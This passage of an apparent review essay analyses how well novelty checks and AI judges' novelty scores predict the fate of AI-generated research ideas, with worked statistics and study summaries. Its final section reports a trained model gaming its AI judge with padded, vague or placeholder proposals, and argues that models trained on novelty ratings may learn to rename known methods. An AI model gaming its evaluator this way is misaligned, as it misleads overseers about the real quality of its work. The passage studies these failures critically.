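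This doesn't necessarily mean that the searches failed to find copied papers. The study counted an idea as novel only if it was original enough for a leading conference, so an obvious combination of two known methods counted as not novel even if nobody had published it. A check that looks for a paper with the same method should pass that idea.

Search results can also make a model too strict. In one example, a model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The same mistake could explain some of the false alarms in the 2026 audit, where the pools contained many related papers.

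*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas with expert judgments, found that models gave reasons much like the experts' but often reached different verdicts. A user who reads only the explanation could easily trust a wrong verdict.

### Filtering 100 ideas

Suppose an agent writes 100 ideas and 24 of them repeat published work, the same share that experts confirmed in an audit of 50 documents. A check that catches 51% of copies would remove 12 and leave 12. Gupta and Pruthi did not measure false alarms, so the number of new ideas the check would wrongly remove is unknown. If it removed none, about 14% of the remaining 88 ideas would be copies. If it also removed 51% of the new ideas, only about 37 of them would remain, and copies would still make up 24% of the ideas left.

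The first AI Scientist's check would remove all 24 copies if the source were always among the papers it read, as it was in the 2026 audit. It would also wrongly reject 39 of the 76 new ideas, leaving 37. At the lower false alarm rate from the human-checked sample, about 46 would remain.

In practice, the check would have to find the sources first. The table shows the results if the search finds them 58% of the time, the estimate for Claude from the disguised-paper test. It assumes that when the search misses a copy's source, the check treats the copy the same way it treats a new idea.

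| Check | Source always found: old, new | Source found 58% of the time: old, new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's search check, assuming no false alarms | 3, 76 | 12, 76 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 0, 37 | 5, 37 |
| Filter of Si and colleagues | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| CoI-Agent | 1, 73 | 10, 73 |
| ClaimNov | 1, 75 | 10, 75 |

The AI Scientist's check appears to remove more copies than CoI-Agent, but it does so by rejecting about half of everything it cannot match. About 12% of the surviving ideas would be old in both cases. If a check recognises every source it finds, the proportion of old ideas among the survivors is

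24 × (1 − f) / (24 × (1 − f) + 76)

where f is the share of sources that the search finds. The false alarm rate cancels out, because it removes new ideas and unmatched copies equally. A stricter check therefore doesn't make the surviving ideas more likely to be new unless it also finds more of the sources. It just leaves fewer of them.

Even these numbers may be optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that checks recognise natural rediscoveries as well as they recognise planted copies. ClaimNov caught only 18% of the 407 ideas that a model had matched to earlier papers. At that rate, about 20 of the 24 would go undetected even if the pool contained every source.

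## Whether novelty scores predict how an idea turns out

In the execution trial, a proposal's novelty score barely predicted the novelty score of the finished project. Si and colleagues report a correlation of −0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ideas, where 0 means the two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

The table gives the correlation between each score before and after execution. The 95% ranges in brackets use Fisher's method, a standard approximation, with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas.

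| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 (−0.42 to 0.39) | −0.08 (−0.52 to 0.38) |
| Excitement | −0.32 (−0.64 to 0.09) | 0.21 (−0.27 to 0.60) |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.54) | 0.02 (−0.44 to 0.47) |
| Overall | −0.09 (−0.48 to 0.32) | 0.16 (−0.32 to 0.57) |

Each correlation compares a score with a later version of the same score. The novelty row measures whether two sets of reviewers agreed about how original an idea was, not whether the more original ideas worked. Participants kept the proposed method, so the two sets of novelty scores should have agreed if both were accurate. A correlation near zero suggests that at least one set mostly reflected something other than originality.

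Someone deciding what to fund would rather know whether novelty scores given before execution predicted effectiveness afterwards. The paper does not report that correlation, although the team has released its data. The closest figure is a correlation of 0.29 between novelty and effectiveness scores for the finished projects, but the same reviewers gave both scores and could see the results. Novelty scores given months earlier by other people, with no results to look at, would probably predict effectiveness less well.

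### What a correlation is worth

A weak correlation can still be useful to someone with many ideas to choose from. In the bell-curve model used earlier for selection signals, picking the top-scoring idea out of N gains r × m(N) standard deviations on average. The formula follows from splitting the outcome into two parts, with everything measured in standard deviations from the average:

outcome = r × score + √(1 − r²) × luck

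where "luck" covers everything about the outcome that the score does not capture. Picking the top-scoring idea raises the first part but leaves luck at its average of zero. For 100 ideas, m, the expected top score, is about 2.51.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Expected outcome of the top idea out of 100 | Chance that it beats a random idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | Novelty scores of AI ideas | −0.05 | 49% |
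| 0.17 | Effectiveness scores of AI ideas | 0.43 | 62% |
| 0.5 | A hypothetical good score | 1.25 | 83% |

Testing two random ideas by experiment and keeping the better one, instead of relying on scores, gives an expected gain of 0.56 standard deviations if the experiments measure quality accurately. That is more than the expected gain from picking the top-scoring proposal out of 100 when scores have a correlation of 0.17 with quality. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the top-scoring proposal would give about the same gain as testing five or six random ideas and keeping the best. At the trial's average of 94 hours per AI idea, a score that good would save roughly 400 hours of work.

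The estimate for novelty is very uncertain. Across its 95% range, the idea rated most novel out of 100 would turn out between 1.05 standard deviations below average and 0.97 above. The trial therefore doesn't show whether picking AI ideas by novelty is harmful, useless or quite helpful.

### Is novelty worse than the other scores?

The correlation of −0.02 is not enough to conclude that novelty is an especially poor guide. Among AI ideas, excitement had a lower correlation than novelty, and all eight ranges in the table include zero. Effectiveness had the highest correlation among AI ideas, but its correlation among human ideas was close to zero. A trial would need about 260 completed ideas, or some 24,000 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17.

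Combining the human and AI ideas narrows the ranges a little, if we assume that the true correlation is the same for both. The correlation is then −0.05 for novelty (range −0.35 to 0.27) and 0.11 for effectiveness (range −0.21 to 0.41). A correlation as high as 0.5 is therefore unlikely for either score, at least when the outcome is other reviewers' scores.

Disagreement among reviewers also makes correlations look smaller than they are. The usual formula is

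observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Reliability is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between ideas. If it was 0.4 for the proposals and 0.6 for the finished projects, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.24, which is inside the combined range for novelty. The two reliability figures are illustrative, but reviewers of the proposals did agree only slightly more often than chance. The trial could therefore have been too noisy to detect a real link between an idea's originality and its later novelty score.

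Someone choosing between proposals has only the noisy scores given before execution. That noise makes the choice worse, and the only remedy is to pay for more reviewers. Noise in the scores given after execution instead hides gains that the chooser really made. Correcting only for this second kind of noise, at a reliability of 0.6, raises the correlation for effectiveness from 0.17 to 0.22 and leaves the correlation for novelty at about −0.02.

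The execution scores are also opinions. Even the effectiveness score is a reviewer's judgment of whether the method beat established alternatives. Reviewers had experimental results, but they could still disagree about whether a small improvement mattered or whether the comparison was fair.

### Tests against measured results

Other researchers have avoided this problem by using results that a computer can score. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents seven problems from machine learning competitions, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data. The agents proposed methods and wrote the code, and the benchmark scored each method on hidden test data. OpenAI's o1 model then rated the idea behind each solution from 1 to 5 for innovativeness. The correlation between that rating and measured performance was −0.06.

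Ratings for other qualities, such as validity and rigour, also correlated only weakly with the results. As in the execution trial, novelty ratings were not clearly worse predictors than the others.

The agents' coding ability may explain much of this. On average, an agent running on GPT-4o achieved 5.4% of the best human competitors' improvement. When the researchers gave it ideas from leading papers and top competitors, it achieved 3.5%. If an agent cannot turn a winning idea into a good result, no rating of its ideas will predict its results well. Human ideas did raise the success rate in a separate test that allowed repeated attempts, so the quality of an idea had some effect.

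Zhang, Zhou and colleagues add in their survey that a method's effectiveness does not measure its novelty, so the −0.06 does not show that o1 misjudged how new the ideas were. They are right, because a method can be entirely new and fail. But the result still counts against using such a rating to decide which ideas to run.

A more direct approach is to predict the experiment's result and ignore novelty. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads two research ideas and predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. In a test on 35 ideas that recruited researchers had carried out, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

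This accuracy can be converted into a correlation. If scores and results follow a bell curve, a score with correlation r picks the better of two random ideas with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so 63.6% corresponds to an r of about 0.41. Choosing the best of 100 ideas with such a score would gain about 1.04 standard deviations, over twice the gain at 0.17. With only 35 ideas, however, chance could easily have moved the accuracy by 15 percentage points. A predictor of this kind also offers no protection against rediscovery. A reworded copy of a method that is known to work should score very well.

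### Comparing ideas with later papers

Running experiments is expensive, so some researchers check whether an AI-generated idea resembles work published later. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) did this with 200 ideas on ten AI topics. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote 100 of them with access to papers from before June 2023 and the other 100 from little more than the name of the topic.

Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. An idea matched a paper if their cosine similarity was at least 0.96. Every paper received an impact score:

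impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citations are scaled from 0 to 1, and venue counts as 1 for a leading conference and 0 otherwise. Each idea received the impact score of its best match, or zero if it had no match.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated each idea from 1 to 10 on four qualities. The table gives the correlations between its ratings and the impact scores, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

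| Rating by the AI judge | Ideas written with access to papers | Ideas written without |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29* | −0.14 |
| Expected impact | −0.22* | −0.15 |
| Feasibility | 0.25* | 0.01 |
| Overall | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The significant novelty correlation has a 95% range of roughly −0.46 to −0.10. The two novelty correlations do not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether access to papers affected the relationship.

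Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research, and the individual cases fit this. The judge gave an overall score of 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for alignment in systems of several AI agents, but the proposal was so broad that it matched no paper. The judge gave 7.3 to a more technical idea about making image generators cheaper to run, which matched a paper with 53 citations.

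But the test's design partly builds in the negative correlation. Most research extends earlier research, so later papers tend to appear close to existing ones. An idea close to the existing literature should get a low novelty rating and will have many later papers near it, while an idea far from the literature should get a high rating and have few. The correlation could therefore be negative even if the judge measured novelty perfectly and the most novel ideas were excellent.

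Using only the best match strengthens this effect. The ideas written with access to papers averaged 9.0 matches each, compared with 3.3 for the others. The most cited of nine papers will usually have more citations than the most cited of three, so an idea on a crowded topic gets more chances at a high score.

Jiang calls this tendency conformity bias and considers it an acceptable limitation when measuring whether ideas anticipate real research. That is reasonable for comparing forecasts, but the bias is a serious problem for testing whether novelty ratings identify good ideas, because an idea that nobody has pursued gets the same score of zero as a bad one.

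A high score in this test could also reflect rediscovery. The scoring formula does not penalize repeating a paper from before June 2023, and a copy of an influential method would have many follow-up papers nearby. Llama 3.3's training data also runs to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict, so it may include some of the papers the model was credited with predicting. This overlap makes leaks more likely, although Jiang treats it as a safety margin against them. One successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators. The IP-Adapter paper has 1,397 citations and came out in August 2023, so the model may have reproduced the method from its training data.

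Broader ideas are also easier to match with later papers. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) set up 624 forecasting tasks across 52 topics. In each, a model read a field's literature up to a certain date and proposed up to five ideas, and an AI judge decided whether later papers had carried them out. The older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. Qwen2.5's forecasts were also broader, but the researchers could not determine how much of its lead came from this.

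Vague ideas did badly in Jiang's test and may have done well in this one, probably because the matching rules differ. A strict similarity threshold excludes an idea that is too general to resemble any single paper, whereas a judge can accept a specific paper as an example of a general forecast. Neither rule measures how good a vague idea is.

### What AI judges' novelty scores track

Since experts are expensive, most systems use an AI judge to rate novelty. The survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reports a test on 93 ideas that experts had rated. A specialised novelty score correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.384, and ratings from GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model, correlated at 0.385.

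If a judge can predict outcomes only by imitating experts, its correlation with outcomes is its correlation with the experts' ratings multiplied by those ratings' correlation with outcomes. If these were 0.38 and 0.17, the judge's correlation with outcomes would be only about 0.065. Choosing its top-rated idea out of 100 would then improve the outcome by an average of 0.16 standard deviations over choosing at random.

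But an AI judge that disagrees with experts is not necessarily wrong, because it might notice things they miss. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) gives some evidence for this from finished conference papers. Human reviewers' scores correlated with later citations at 0.57, and scores from three AI methods correlated at 0.24 to 0.38. The best AI method rated papers in groups of five. Its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.24, and their correlation with citations was still 0.30 after controlling for the human scores.

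These were overall scores for complete papers, so they can't show how well a novelty rating predicts how a plan turns out. They suggest that the hypothetical 0.5 is realistic when reviewers have a finished paper and citations are the outcome. Citations are biased towards popular topics, much like Jiang's impact score.

The evidence on novelty in published papers is less encouraging. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compares review scores with several measures of what happened to papers after publication. The correlations involving novelty were between 0.04 and 0.10 for most language models and −0.10 for human reviewers. Correlations this small would be of little use for picking papers.

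AI judges also tend to bunch their novelty scores. On the benchmark *Is this Idea Novel?*, which uses a five-point scale, models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 and avoided calling anything "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports the same tendency toward the middle of the scale in six more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If most of 100 ideas receive a 3 or a 4, dozens will be tied, and the scores will be little help in choosing the best one.

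Judges asked which of two ideas is more novel have to make a finer distinction, and they often can't make it consistently. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* asked its judges each question six times, reversing the order of the two ideas half the time. With some settings, even Claude Opus 4.6 split its votes evenly on 35% of the pairs.

These judges are often used to compare idea-generation systems. The same study tested this use with ideas from a stronger and a weaker model in the same family. Changing only the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer who tries several prompts could therefore measure a large improvement in novelty without changing the ideas.

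The scoring rule can have a similar effect. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had AI judges score research questions, a model won if the best of its five questions outscored the one question from a real paper. If all six questions were equally good and the scores were random, with no ties, the model would win five times out of six. The real advantage is smaller because the scores ran only from 0 to 3, which makes ties likely. This rule probably still explains some of the judges' apparent preference for AI questions.

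Sinhahajari and colleagues also had the judges score how narrow each question was, for instance whether it stayed too close to one paper or dataset. Those scores agreed better with the experts' views on which questions were non-obvious. Part of the disagreement about novelty may therefore come from asking the judges one broad question, while experts consider several things.

### Aiming for a high novelty score

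So far, the question has been whether a novelty score can identify good ideas. A further problem arises when people select or train a system to get high scores, because they reward anything that raises the score. A simple model divides a rating into three parts:

rating = real novelty + presentation + noise

Suppose a novelty rating is the sum of real novelty, presentation and noise, and that these parts are independent and follow bell curves. Picking the highest of N ratings then raises each part, on average, by its variance divided by the standard deviation of the whole rating, times m(N), the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If the variances are 1, 1 and 2, the rating has a standard deviation of 2, and the winner out of 100 will be rated about 5 points above average. Real novelty accounts for 1.25 of those points, presentation for 1.25, and noise for 2.5.

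In this model, selecting ideas by their novelty rating still increases real novelty, but much less than the rating suggests. Selection can even reduce it if good presentation tends to go with weak content, or if training changes how the AI writes. Renaming a known method is easier than finding an unpublished one, so an AI trained to raise its novelty ratings may learn to rename known methods.

Rewording and vagueness could both raise an idea's novelty rating by making any overlap with earlier work harder to see. A reworded copy that readers fail to recognise can receive the same rating as an original idea. A vague proposal is hard to match with an earlier paper because it contains few specific steps to compare.

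Ideas rated as more novel may also be less practical. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots the expert ratings from the 2024 study and finds a very slight negative correlation (−0.07) between novelty and feasibility scores. The paper also compares five ways to generate ideas with AI, and no method came first for both originality and feasibility.

Nobody seems to have tested the central concern directly by training a model to maximise novelty ratings and then searching for the sources of its ideas. The closest evidence is from *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to propose solutions to research questions. An AI judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and rewarded the model if the proposal's main method matched the paper's.

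During training, the model found several ways to get the reward without a good idea. Some proposals were far too long, some were full of irrelevant detail, and others were vague and generic. In the most striking cases, the model left a placeholder where the idea should have been. Because the judge was given the question and the real abstract, it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

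This is good evidence that training can exploit a judge's weaknesses, including its tolerance of vagueness. It is only indirect evidence about novelty, because the experiment rewarded matching a published paper, so there was no reason to disguise the repetition of an existing method.

Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two AI analysts who debate each proposal and a third model that decides. On 177 examples with expert labels, the share of rewards that the experts agreed with rose from 85% to 100%. But the researchers had used the same examples to compare their earlier prompts and designs, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the new system would do on other examples.

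Other developers have tried to design rewards that prevent the problem. In *DeepInnovator* (2026), one model suggests improvements to an idea and a separate one scores it, so the generator cannot raise its score by repeating the suggestions or padding the text. *TIGER* (2026) rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring how well it suits a particular researcher's taste, and subtracts points if the idea largely repeats or repackages existing work.

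Neutral rewriting should help against persuasive language, but an invented term for a known technique could survive the rewrite if the rewriting model doesn't recognise the technique. The penalty for repackaged work has a similar limit, because the judge in *TIGER* compares an idea with a literature review prepared for the task and could easily miss a source that the review leaves out.

Wording matters less when the reward comes from an experiment, but this reward does not encourage novelty either. Si and colleagues trained a model with experimental results as the reward, and it came to repeat a few simple ideas. Its reasoning also became much shorter.
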